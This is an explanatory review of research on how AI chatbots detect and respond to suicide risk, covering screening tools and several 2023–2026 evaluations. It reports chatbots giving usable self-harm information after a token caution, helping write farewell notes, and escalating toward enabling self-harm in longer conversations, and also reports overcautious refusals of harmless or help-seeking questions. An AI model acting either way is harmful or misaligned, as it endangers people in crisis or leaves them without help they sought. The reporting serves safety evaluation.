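# Clinical safety of AI therapy in suicidal crises: missed risk, missing empathy and what engineering can fix

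## What is a suicidal crisis, and what should a listener do?

A suicidal crisis is a period in which a person may act on thoughts of ending their life. Suicide causes more than 720,000 deaths a year worldwide (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026, *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*), and far more people think about it than attempt it. Some of them now tell a chatbot, and most of the chatbots they use have no connection with health care. A chatbot's clinical safety in a crisis depends on whether it detects the danger and whether the person then gets help from a human. Crisis counsellors and clinicians have worked on both problems for decades, so their practice is the natural standard for judging a chatbot.

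Readers in crisis can call or text 988 in the United States, or contact a local crisis line elsewhere. A crisis line is a phone, text or chat service whose staff are trained to help people in crisis.

### From a passing wish to acute risk

Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life, ranging from a passing wish to be dead to a detailed plan. It is common. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues, 2026) cites a federal survey in which about 13.2 million adults in the United States, or 5.2%, reported serious thoughts of suicide. Acute risk is a much narrower term, meaning that a person may act on such thoughts within hours or days.

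Clinicians try to distinguish a range of states between the two. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for a meeting of AI companies, clinicians and people who have lived through suicidal crises, sets out the usual order: a passive wish to be dead, active thoughts of suicide, planning, intent, preparation, attempt. People move toward crisis and back again rather than through these states in sequence, sometimes within a single conversation, so a judgement that was right at the first message may be wrong by the twentieth.

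A listener relies mostly on what the person discloses. The disclosure may be explicit, when the person says they are suicidal, or indirect, when they only hint at it through hopelessness, a farewell or a telling question. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a psychological theory that the desire for suicide can develop when people feel both that they are a burden on others and that they don't belong with them. A person may express either feeling without mentioning death. Other hints are even harder to interpret. The instructions for Sona, a mental health chatbot that Glasner and colleagues tested in 2026, list giving away possessions, withdrawing from other people, and sudden calm after a depression. Any of these can be innocent, and the instructions tell Sona to ask directly about safety when such signs occur together.

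Detection means recognising from what a person writes that they may be at risk. Escalation means moving the person from the chatbot to human help. This can range from showing a crisis number to having a clinician call them.

Detecting suicide risk is a more modest aim than predicting suicide, and a more realistic one. Elbarbary and colleagues note that forecasts of suicidal behaviour from risk factors alone have done only slightly better than chance. Saltz and Leibowicz quote an estimate by Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, that three or four of every hundred people at high risk will die by suicide over the next couple of years. Nobody knows in advance which of them will. A fair test of any listener, human or software, is therefore whether they noticed the signs and acted sensibly on them.

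### What a trained listener does

The first step is to ask, in plain words, whether the person is thinking about suicide. Many people, including doctors, avoid asking because they fear planting the idea. Researchers have tested that fear repeatedly and found little support for it. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2017), a meta-analysis of thirteen articles, found no significant harm from asking. Cappelli, Polihronis and Cloutier, in *What's the harm in asking?*, reviewed seventeen studies and pooled the eight that compared people who had been asked about suicide with people who had not. Asking had no statistically significant effect on suicidal thoughts and behaviour, self-injury or distress, though they want more good randomised trials before they consider the question settled. The questions in their review came from questionnaires and interviewers, and a chatbot is similar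 enough to both that fear of planting the idea is a weak reason for it not to ask.

A listener has strong reason to ask about suicidal thoughts, since people often do not volunteer them. *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses* describes software that used what people wrote about themselves to estimate how much support they needed. The simpler version was accurate overall but tended to miss suicidality in particular, and adding one explicit question about suicidality improved it significantly.

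Denying suicidal thoughts when asked is weak evidence that a person is safe. A meta-analysis of 70 studies found that 60% of people who died by suicide had not expressed suicidal ideation when asked beforehand, according to Mad in America's *Meta-Analysis Finds Asking About Suicidal Thoughts Does Not Predict Suicide*. The share was 80% outside psychiatric settings. Some of these people may have concealed their thoughts, and others may not yet have had them.

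If the answer is yes, the listener asks about intent, plan and means: whether the person means to act, whether they have worked out how and when, and whether they have what they would need within reach. The answers help distinguish someone with frightening but fleeting thoughts from someone who may not be safe tonight, and they determine how quickly the next steps must happen.

Then the two of them write a safety plan together. It lists the person's own warning signs, things that help them cope, people they can turn to, emergency contacts and ways to put the means of suicide out of reach. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that a referral such as "call 988", which is what many chatbots offer, is not a safety plan.

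A good listener also stays with the person in crisis. In the procedure that Glasner and colleagues followed, when someone reports having suicidal thoughts at that moment, the clinician tries to keep them on the telephone through the assessment and safety planning, while a colleague gets in touch with the emergency contact the person named at enrolment. If nobody answers the first call, the team emails crisis resources and tries up to three more times over the next three days. Everyone fills in the questionnaire again after 30 days.

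The last step is to hand the person over to care. In what clinicians call a "warm handoff," the first helper brings the person directly to the next one instead of passing on a number or a form. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research that found warm handoffs significantly more effective than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety. In an emergency, handover can mean, as a last resort, transport to a hospital or a request that local services check on the person at home. But some people avoid crisis lines because they fear the police or an involuntary stay in a psychiatric ward, and the same fear can keep them from telling anyone the truth.

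People without clinical training can do some of this. A common short course called QPR, for "Question, Persuade, Refer", trains members of the public to ask about suicide, persuade the person to accept help and direct them to it. People with this training are called gatekeepers. One person whom Saltz and Leibowicz consulted asked whether chatbots might best be seen as gatekeepers too. That role is a reasonable minimum to ask of software, and it requires more than showing a crisis number on a screen, because persuading someone to accept help takes conversation.

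### Three screening tools

Clinicians rarely rely on conversation alone. Three standard sets of questions recur in research on chatbots, and each gives a different kind of answer.

The PHQ-9 is a nine-question form about symptoms of depression. Its last question, item 9, is how often in the past two weeks the person has had thoughts of being "better off dead or of hurting yourself in some way". Answers run from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), and many services follow up any score above zero. The question is quick to answer and picks up a broad range of people. In April 2026, 81 of the 624 adults (13%) who joined the first phase of the Sona study scored at least 1. But the question combines a wish to be dead with thoughts of self-harm and covers two weeks, so a clinician cannot tell from a positive answer whether the person has a plan or how they are today.

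The Ask Suicide-Screening Questions focus more on the present. Four yes-or-no questions cover recent suicidal thoughts and any past attempt, and a single yes makes the screen positive. The clinician then asks a fifth: "Are you having thoughts of killing yourself right now?" A yes makes the result an "acute positive" and starts the emergency procedure. If the answer is no, the result is a "non-acute positive", which still requires a fuller assessment but not an emergency response. Someone who made an attempt twenty years ago and feels well today would fall into the non-acute group.

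The Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale goes into the most detail. It grades the severity of suicidal thoughts in five steps, from a wish to be dead to intent with a plan, and separately records how intense the thoughts are, what the person has already done and how dangerous any attempt was. Daray, Grendas and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of fatal and non-fatal suicide attempts*, pooled 27 studies that followed people after an assessment on the scale. People with a past attempt had about 2.8 times the odds of a later non-fatal attempt. Each step up in the severity of thoughts was associated with 46% higher odds, which compounds to roughly four and a half times between the bottom step and the top. The scale therefore sorts people by risk at the group level, but most of the studies took place in psychiatric emergency services rather than among the general public that uses chatbots.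 Only two studies looked at deaths, too few to pool. Kelly Posner, who led the scale's development, co-wrote the paper.

The best single guide to a person's future risk is what they have done before. Saltz and Leibowicz observe that most AI systems have no access to that history, so a chatbot usually has to rely on what the user chooses to type.

### The chatbots people confide in

A general-purpose chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, is an assistant that its makers did not build for mental health care. People use it for homework, recipes and code, and some also use it in a crisis. A companion chatbot, such as Replika or the characters on Character.AI, plays a friend, a partner or a fictional figure. Companies design and sell purpose-built chatbots, such as Wysa, Noah AI and Sona, for mental health support.

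Companies do not offer the first two kinds as health care, but purpose-built chatbots vary by product. Glasner and colleagues call Sona "a benign wellness tool", even though clinicians supported it during their study. Elbarbary and colleagues include a more clinical example, Jaspr Health, a program for suicidal patients in hospital emergency departments. Researchers also classify the same product differently. Elbarbary and colleagues list Replika beside Jaspr Health as a purpose-built clinical platform, while Saltz and Leibowicz class it as a companion app, which is how most of its users would know it. Whether a chatbot is offered as health care matters to the user because a therapist has a duty of care and works within legal rules about when to act on a threat to life, while someone who confides in a general-purpose chatbot at night, perhaps because it is free and available, has no such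 relationship with it.

*Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites surveys in which 24% to 47% of adults had used chatbots for mental health support, depending on the group surveyed. Heavy chatbot use and suicidal thoughts are both common among young people. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* cites a 2025 survey in which 64% of American teenagers had used an AI chatbot and 28% did so daily, and a 2023 survey in which one in five high school students had considered attempting suicide.

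The best-known figures on suicidal disclosure come from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that in a given week 0.15% of ChatGPT's users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Platformer calculated that this was about 1.2 million people, since ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent. The user estimate excludes people who only hinted, or who spoke of wishing to be dead without any sign of a plan or intent, so the number who brought suicidal thoughts of some kind to ChatGPT was probably larger than 1.2 million.

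The figure also doesn't show that ChatGPT attracts suicidal people or makes anyone suicidal. It counts what people typed in one week, whereas the 5.2% of American adults in the federal survey reported having had suicidal thoughts, whether or not they had told anyone.

The number of users has since grown by half. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February, gave a weekly total of more than 900 million but no new estimate of the suicidal share. By November 2026 the total was 1.2 billion, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), which relays figures from ChatGPT's head of consumer product. If the share had stayed at 0.15%, it would amount to about 1.8 million people a week. This figure is rough at best, because OpenAI warned in 2025 that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved.

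### Two ways to be wrong

Suppose 1,000 people write to a chatbot and ten of them are at risk. Software flags eight of the ten, along with 40 people who are not at risk. The two at-risk people it missed are false negatives, and the 40 it flagged needlessly are false positives. Only one in six of the 48 flags is correct, a proportion called the positive predictive value. If the software's makers lowered the threshold for flagging, it might catch nine of the ten, but it would also flag perhaps 100 people who are not at risk.

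Human professionals also miss risk and raise false alarms. *Effective communication in eliciting and responding to suicidal thoughts* (McCabe, Garside and colleagues, 2016) reports that a British national inquiry into suicides found that most people who took their lives had been judged "low risk" by mental health services at their final contact. False positives do less visible damage, and Daray and colleagues mention wasted resources, stigma and trouble at work, especially for soldiers and others in sensitive jobs. The harm depends on what follows the false alarm. A needless question about suicide takes a moment of the user's time, but a needless visit from the police can do far more harm, so a sensible system asks about suicide early and waits longer before sending for help.

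The rarity of suicidal disclosures makes the balance harder to strike and also affects OpenAI's own estimates. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If its software wrongly flagged 0.1% of ChatGPT users, those errors would make up two thirds of the published figure. Missed disclosures would lower the published figure.

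## Do chatbots recognise suicide risk in a single message?

The simplest way to test a chatbot is to send it one message and score the reply. Researchers first tried this on phone assistants. In 2016 Adam Miner and colleagues told four of them, in plain words, that the speaker was suicidal. Three treated the statement as a cause for concern, but only two, Apple's Siri and Google Now, referred the speaker to a crisis line. The first studies of ChatGPT, in 2023, asked it for a clinical judgement instead. In *Beyond human expertise*, Elyoseph and Levkovich (2023) gave ChatGPT descriptions of a fictional patient, varying how much the patient felt like a burden and how little they felt they belonged. They then compared its ratings with those of mental health professionals. ChatGPT consistently underestimated the risk of a suicide attempt, and according to Elbarbary and colleagues it put high-risk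 cases at the 5th percentile. *Suicide Risk Assessments Through the Eyes of ChatGPT-3.5 Versus ChatGPT-4* (2023), published by the same pair the next month, compared two versions. ChatGPT-3.5 still fell short of the professionals. ChatGPT-4 roughly matched them on the chance of an attempt but overestimated the patient's suicidal ideation and mental pain.

Chatbots can also overestimate suicide risk. Elbarbary and colleagues describe a 2025 study of cases involving military veterans, in which ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini underestimated the risk in the most acute cases and overestimated it in the least acute. GPT-4o recommended a hospital stay for every veteran, so its recommendations couldn't help anyone decide which of them needed urgent admission.

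Teenagers often ask for advice about "a friend" when they mean themselves, so Campbell, Babb and colleagues (2025) used that kind of indirect disclosure in *An Examination of Generative AI Response to Suicide Inquires*. In March 2023 they told ChatGPT-3.5, Bing Chat and Google Bard about a suicidal friend who had already made an attempt. All three gave a crisis line number, but only Bing gave 988. When the team repeated the questions in summer 2024, the replies were fuller and featured 988 more prominently.

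By then the leading models could also tell a good reply from a bad one. In *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* (March 2025), McBain, Cantor and colleagues had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro rate 48 replies that a helper might give to a suicidal person. The models' ratings correlated with those of expert suicidologists (0.81 to 0.96), but all three models tended to rate the replies too highly, and GPT-4o scored 40 of the 48 higher than the experts did. *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment* reports that Claude did better than trained mental health professionals, GPT-4o about as well as counsellors with a master's degree, and Gemini about as well as untrained school staff. These results don't show how the models themselves would reply to a suicidal person.

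### A question with a hidden purpose

In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots recognised suicide risk in a single message in the spring of 2025. To set their criteria, they identified 17 features of good care in ten guidelines and therapy manuals from bodies such as the American Psychological Association and the US Department of Veterans Affairs. One of the rules therapists work by is that they must not enable suicidal ideation. A psychiatrist on the team helped turn such rules into test messages, two for each of five symptoms, each with a yes-or-no question for marking the reply.

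In one of the two messages about suicide, the user says they have just lost their job and then asks a factual question whose answer would be useful to someone planning to end their life. In the other, the user says they want to hurt themselves, chats about the weather, and then asks where to buy something dangerous. In either case, the model failed if its reply supplied the information.

The job-loss message is ambiguous on its own, since someone who has lost a job may have an innocent reason to ask. The team therefore placed it inside real therapy transcripts from clients with suicidal ideation. They cut each transcript after 50 turns, 100, 150 and so on, inserted the message as the client's next turn, and had the model reply as the therapist. They also gave every model a system prompt (instructions the user does not see) that summarised the guidelines and warned against enabling suicidal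 ideation. The prompt helped the models a great deal, while the transcripts helped slightly.

Even with that help, GPT-4o and Meta's Llama models replied inappropriately at least 20% of the time across the five symptoms. They also failed on about one in five of the suicide messages. Sixteen licensed therapists who answered the same messages without the transcripts replied appropriately 93% of the time. The largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, did no better overall than the smaller ones, although all of them did better than the older Llama 2.

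The individual replies to the job-loss message reveal more than the averages. GPT-4o urged the user to contact a professional or a support line if they were thinking of harming themselves, but then answered the question, so it failed even though its reply clearly addressed the risk of suicide. Llama 3.1 405B treated the question as a request for distraction and answered too. The 70-billion-parameter version passed because it replied, in effect, that a therapist was the wrong person to ask, though nothing in its reply showed that it had detected a risk. The smallest version, with 8 billion parameters, passed by turning the conversation back to the lost job. The test measures whether a model withholds dangerous information. That matters a great deal, but it is a different skill from detecting risk, and a model can score low even if it detects the danger.

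Moore and colleagues also typed the ten messages into five chatbots that the public could use for therapy or emotional support. About half of the replies were appropriate. Noni, from the therapy platform 7 Cups, and a "Therapist" character on Character.ai both gave the job-loss user the information they asked for. The other three passed, although one, a therapist bot from OpenAI's GPT Store, offered to look up the answer if the user would find that helpful.

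The "one in five" failure rate is based on only two messages about suicide, and the team warned against treating the experiment as a benchmark. A test message inserted into someone else's therapy session can also seem unrelated to the conversation. The figure is best understood as how often these models failed on two deliberately tricky messages, under favourable instructions, in early 2025.

### When is a direct answer the wrong one?

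The right response to both of those traps was to withhold the answer. Most questions about suicide are less clear-cut, and a second team set out to cover the whole range. *Chatbots Offer Inconsistent Answers to Suicide-Related Queries* (Psychiatric News, 2025) describes their study, which Ryan McBain of the research organisation RAND and colleagues published in the journal *Psychiatric Services* in August 2025. Clinicians sorted 30 questions into five levels of risk, from very low to very high. The team then put each question 100 times to each of ChatGPT (running GPT-4o mini), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and recorded whether each of the 9,000 replies answered the question directly.

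The chatbots did well on the questions that clinicians rated lowest and highest in risk. Elbarbary and colleagues report that ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk questions, and that no chatbot directly answered a very-high-risk one. However, the odds of a direct answer to a low-, medium- or high-risk question were not statistically different from the odds for a very-low-risk one. ChatGPT and Claude both answered some questions whose answers could make an attempt more dangerous. Claude's odds of answering directly were twice ChatGPT's, while Gemini's were about one eleventh of ChatGPT's.

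Gemini's figure does not show that it performed best of the three. One of the questions that clinicians placed in the medium group comes from a person who says they are having suicidal thoughts and asks for advice. A crisis counsellor would answer that person directly. A chatbot that declines to discuss the subject has failed them, even if the refusal looks safe in a table.

Refusing harmless questions also does damage. Someone who asks how common suicide is may be a student, a bereaved parent or a person working up to saying something about themselves. If the chatbot refuses, all of them learn that the subject is off limits, and the last may not try again. When the motive is unclear, the chatbot can usually give whatever information is safe and ask what prompted the question. McBain's measure cannot identify such replies, because it records only whether the chatbot answered. HealthDay's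 *Chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions* quotes McBain as proposing more training on feedback from clinicians, so that the models' replies follow expert judgement more closely.

All three of those models date from 2024. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) put the same 30 questions to GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, again 100 times each, and added Ash, a purpose-built chatbot from Slingshot AI. A model judge (a language model that scores another model's replies against a rubric) classified each reply as direct or not. The table gives the percentage of direct answers at each level.

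| Clinicians' rating of the question | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | Ash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low risk | 100 | 100 | 100 | 5 |
| Low risk | 89–93 (range of the three) | 89–93 | 89–93 | 27 |
| Medium risk | 62 | 69 | 66 | 18 |
| High risk | 34 | 79 | 56 | 0 |
| Very high risk | 0 | 14 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

GPT-5's share of direct answers fell with each step up in risk, a gradation McBain's team had looked for but not found in the 2024 models. Its successors did less well. GPT-5.1 answered high-risk questions more often than medium-risk ones. It also gave direct answers in the very-high-risk group, nearly all of them to a single question, which it answered in 81 of 100 tries. GPT-5.2 answered almost none of the very-high-risk questions but more than half of the high-risk ones. Newer versions were therefore not always safer, even within one company's series and over a few months.

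Some direct answers in the high-risk group may not have been harmful. One of the five questions comes from a person who feels they have run out of treatments and asks whether suicide can ever be justified. A direct answer to that question gets the same score whether it is helpful or harmful. The other four questions ask for facts about methods, and direct answers to those are much harder to defend.

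Ash made the opposite error. It gave no direct answer to any high-risk question, but it also answered only one in twenty of the very-low-risk ones. Stamatis and colleagues present Ash's lower rate of direct answers as an advantage over GPT-5. Their summary lists 11.27% for Ash and 54.4% for GPT-5 among its rates of "enabling or harmful content", but those figures are the shares of direct answers to all 30 questions, including the harmless ones. Ash therefore scores better partly because it didn't directly answer questions that were safe to answer. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI. The trial was large and its counts are useful, but the team tested Ash without the product's separate risk classifier and the OpenAI models without ChatGPT's surrounding safeguards, so neither set of results shows exactly what a user would have seen.

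### How often is a single reply harmful?

*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2026), published in June, used existing messages rather than a list of 30 questions written by researchers. It pooled 12 public datasets of counselling transcripts, support-forum posts, synthetic conversations and exchanges with chatbots, which held about 239,000 user messages, and drew 2,046 at random for the test. GPT-4o mini sorted these into six kinds of crisis or "no crisis". It produced no final label for two messages and classed 60% of the rest as "no crisis". It labelled 380 as suicidal ideation and 139 as self-harm without any wish to die.

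Five models then answered each message three times, producing 30,660 replies. The models were GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 nano (the smallest GPT-5), Meta's Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek-V3.2 and xAI's Grok 4 Fast. Each received only the message, with no instructions or earlier conversation. GPT-4o mini also served as the judge, scoring every reply from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate) against criteria that the team's clinicians and members with lived experience had helped write. How well such a judge can substitute for a clinician is a separate question.

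Across all messages, the share of harmful replies was small, from 0.26% for GPT-5 nano to 2.79% for Grok 4 Fast. But most of the messages carried no risk, so the overall figures make every model look safer than it is. The breakdown by category, from the first preprint version of Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025), gives the percentage of replies with the lowest score.

| Category (number of messages) | GPT-5 nano | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-4o mini | Llama 4 Scout | Grok 4 Fast |
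|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal ideation (380) | 0.35 | 0.96 | 1.14 | 2.19 | 6.40 |
| Self-harm (139) | 1.20 | 1.92 | 2.88 | 4.80 | 17.51 |
| Anxiety crisis (177) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Substance abuse or withdrawal (77) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.43 |
| Violent thoughts (21) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.59 | 3.17 |
| Risk-taking behaviour (19) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14.04 |
| No crisis (1,231) | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.38 |
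| All messages (2,044) | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 2.79 |

The figures for violent thoughts and risk-taking are based on about 20 messages each and could easily be far off. Those for suicidal ideation and self-harm are more reliable, and the gap between models is much too wide to be due to chance. Grok 4 Fast gave a harmful reply to a suicidal message about 18 times as often as GPT-5 nano. Many of Grok's worst replies opened with a caution or advice to see a professional, then gave usable instructions. Llama 4 Scout's harmful replies often did the same. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues consider this more misleading than giving the instructions alone, because the opening makes the reply seem careful.

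GPT-4o mini gave harmful replies to only about 1% of suicidal messages, but another 27% of its replies were rated in the middle of the scale. In these, it typically said it was sorry the person felt that way, said it could not provide the help they needed, and suggested a professional. This is the same refusal problem as in McBain's study, but here the people had asked for nothing dangerous.

A failure rate of 0.35% can still affect many people if a chatbot is widely used. OpenAI's weekly estimate of suicidal planning or intent covers about 1.2 million ChatGPT users. If each had sent one message to a chatbot that failed at GPT-5 nano's rate, about 4,200 would have received a harmful reply. The real number could be much higher or lower, because ChatGPT did not run on this model alone and the test messages are not a sample of its traffic. The test messages were also in English and mostly from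 adults, and the researchers had sometimes merged all the user messages in a conversation into one.

### Saying it outright and hinting at it

The most important finding in *Between Help and Harm*, drawn from reading the replies, is that all five models dealt fairly reliably with people who said outright that they were in distress, and did worst with people who hinted or who asked for information without giving a reason. Replies to such questions tended to be neutral and technically accurate, with no attempt to find out why the person was asking. In one case, Llama 4 Scout gave full details in answer to a factual question that the sorting step had labelled as suicidal ideation, and added an emergency number at the end. The study did not score explicit and indirect messages separately, so it does not show how much worse the models did with indirect ones.

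That example also shows that a chatbot able to recognise risk can still give an unsafe reply. GPT-4o mini sorted the messages for the whole study. Given definitions and told to look for a crisis, it agreed with the human experts slightly more often than they agreed with one another. When it was used as an ordinary chatbot, without those instructions, it sometimes just answered the question in the same kinds of message. GPT-4o did much the same in the test by Moore and colleagues, where it raised the possibility of self-harm but still supplied the information later in the same reply. Models of this generation could often recognise risk when told to look for it, but recognising it did not reliably change how they replied.

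Responses to explicit disclosures of suicidal thoughts have clearly improved. In 2016, half of the phone assistants tested offered a crisis line to a person who said they were suicidal. GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, replied to suicidal messages in the top band of the scale 70% of the time, and GPT-5 nano, from August 2025, 98%. Grok 4 Fast, released a month after GPT-5 nano, shows that progress is uneven across companies. The newest model in any of these tests, GPT-5.2, was about a year old by December 2026, so the tests don't show how the chatbots now in use would score.

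The evidence of progress on indirect disclosure is much weaker. Moore and colleagues used two suicide messages, and the second opened with an explicit statement. Most of McBain's questions mention suicide openly but give no hint of who is asking or why, and the GPT-5 series improved on those questions, then lost part of the gain. Most people who ask a factual question whose answer could be used for suicide have no such intention, so treating them all as suicidal would produce many false positives. A trained listener would ask why the person wants to know, but a test of one message and one reply ends before the person can answer.

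## Why is risk missed in longer conversations and everyday tasks?

A person in crisis may never say so in any one message, but may reveal it over twenty messages or through the tasks they ask a chatbot to do. Researchers study this with multi-turn tests, which assess a whole conversation instead of a single reply. Most of these tests use a simulated user, a language model that plays a person in distress, so researchers can repeat the same crisis thousands of times without endangering anyone. In such tests, the leading general-purpose chatbots of 2026 seldom encourage suicide outright. More often, they help with a task that should have prompted them to ask about the user's safety.

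### A farewell note with a crisis number attached

The largest of these tests comes from Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies how AI systems behave. Its findings, published on 31 August 2026, cover more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 model versions. Eight developers, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, released those versions between May 2024 and July 2026. The simulated users had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and Transluce deliberately made many of them hard cases. AI models scored each conversation for 14 behaviours that Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Half of these behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, while the rest, such as helping with fiction about suicide, are less clear-cut.

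Recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they helped users connect with other people more often than older models did. The newest models also reinforced delusions or mania far less often, in 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Transluce could test the older models only through the interface for software developers, without the safeguards in the companies' apps, so the true gap between generations may be smaller or larger than these figures suggest.

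In many of the remaining failures, the model treated the user's situation as a practical task. Recent models would still write creative pieces about suicide when the details suggested that the user was writing about themselves. The few remaining cases in which models helped users prepare for death were mostly of this kind too, such as helping with farewell notes to loved ones. Axios' *Study*, a news report on the evaluation, adds that most of the models were too willing to do such work even when the user's distress should have been apparent.

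The same reply often contained both help and harm. A model might urge the user to seek support and then provide the note or story anyway, whereas older systems were more likely to provide it without expressing concern. That is progress, but checking only for a crisis line number is a poor test of safety, because a reply can include one and still polish a farewell note.

Such a note contains no dangerous information, which may be why a model's safeguards let it through. But writing a farewell can be part of preparing for an attempt, and a chatbot that improves the wording treats it like any other letter. Refusing every request about suicide would be a poor remedy, since novelists write about it and some people write about their own despair to cope. Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, told Axios that a friend had been having Claude write fiction about the friend's own suicide, including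 a prediction of how Schwettmann might react. A person who saw that request would want to know how the friend was before writing any more.

### How risk builds up over a conversation

Transluce's summary shows which behaviours remain, but not when in a conversation they begin. *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes SIM-VAIL, a test that scores every turn separately, where a turn is one user message and its reply. *Nature Medicine* published the final version of the paper in August 2026 as *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*.

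The team built 30 user profiles by pairing five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want from the chatbot. One profile was a depressed user who wanted the chatbot to treat their suffering as meaningful or admirable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each user in three conversations with each of nine chatbots, 810 in total, under instructions never to ask directly for step-by-step help with self-harm. Conversations lasted up to ten turns, with a median of eight, and ended early if the simulated user judged the test complete. A model judge scored each turn from 1 to 10 on 13 kinds of risk, including responding badly to self-harm, agreeing too readily with unsafe ideas and helping to plan risky actions.

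Scores for "concerning behaviour", the broadest of the 13, tended to rise as conversations went on, steeply for users with mania or psychosis and more gradually for users with depression. The conversations fell into four patterns: some stayed safe, some worsened slowly, some worsened after the first turn and stayed bad, and some worsened and then recovered. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest scores and Grok 4 the highest. Newer models were safer than older ones, except for Grok.

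The result most relevant to suicide comes from the simulated depressed users who wanted the chatbot to glorify their suffering. Its replies to them shifted toward enabling self-harm. Much of the rest of SIM-VAIL deals with other harms, such as feeding a compulsive need for reassurance, so its scores don't measure how often chatbots miss suicide risk. The simulated users were also pushing for bad replies, and the University of Oxford, where some of the team work, warns against using the findings to estimate how often such exchanges occur in ordinary use.

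The "loops" in the preprint's title refer to a two-way process in which the chatbot's agreement encourages the user, the user goes further, and the chatbot agrees again. A reviewer for the journal, whose comments appear in the *Peer Review File* (2026), objected that rising scores do not prove this, because a chatbot that escalated regardless of what the user did would produce the same rise. When a conversation stopped early, the team repeated its last score up to turn ten. The reviewer also objected to this, since it could hide a later recovery.

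The reviewer proposed changing one early message and watching what followed, and the team did something similar for the final version. According to the University of Oxford, replacing a single concerning reply early in a conversation made the later exchanges safer. This is the strongest causal evidence in any of the multi-turn studies here, because the researchers changed one thing and observed the effect. A better early reply could help because the user may respond to it differently, and because the chatbot bases each later reply on the conversation so far, which now contains a better example.

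Ten turns is still short. The same reviewer noted that some users, especially in recent tragedies, exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) studies this kind of long relationship with 1,584 simulated users, who each hold 60 sessions with an assistant. In two of the three versions, a scripted crisis occurs halfway through, leaving 30 sessions in which the assistant could follow up.

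Tests with human role-players point to a similar weakness. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes a benchmark from the company Mpathic in which trained psychologists talk to chatbots, following scenarios written by licensed clinicians. The chatbots had trouble with scenarios that only hint at risk rather than express it openly.

### From suicidal thoughts to a plan

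The risk can also change during a conversation, when someone who has been thinking about suicide begins to plan it. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for Singapore's media and technology regulator, compared chatbots at these two stages. They created six fictional users, from a teenage boy to an elderly widow, and wrote two versions of each, one with suicidal thoughts but no plan and one with an explicit plan. A language model played each user for 20 turns.

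Between May and July 2026 the team collected 960 conversations with the public versions of Replika, three Character.AI characters and four general-purpose chatbots. A model judge checked each reply for nine harmful behaviours, such as minimising the user's distress, confirming a harmful belief or taking the place of professional care. It also recorded whether the chatbot responded as seriously as the situation required, which the team call recognition. The table gives the share of conversations with at least five instances of harmful behaviour and the share in which the chatbot fully recognised the risk.

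| Chatbot | Five or more harmful instances (%) | Risk fully recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5 | 44–58 (range of the four companions) |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7 | 44–58 |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0 | 44–58 |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5 | 85 |
| Replika | 76.7 | 44–58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8 | 98 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7 | 99 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0 | 88 |

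How often a chatbot recognised risk was a poor guide to how safely it behaved. Grok 4.3 recognised the risk in most conversations but also behaved harmfully in most, while Claude Sonnet 5 recognised it less often than Gemini or GPT-5.5 and caused the least harm. Across the general-purpose chatbots, the correlation between better recognition and fewer harmful replies was weak (−0.165). Even with the two safest chatbots, nearly half of the conversations contained at least one harmful behaviour.

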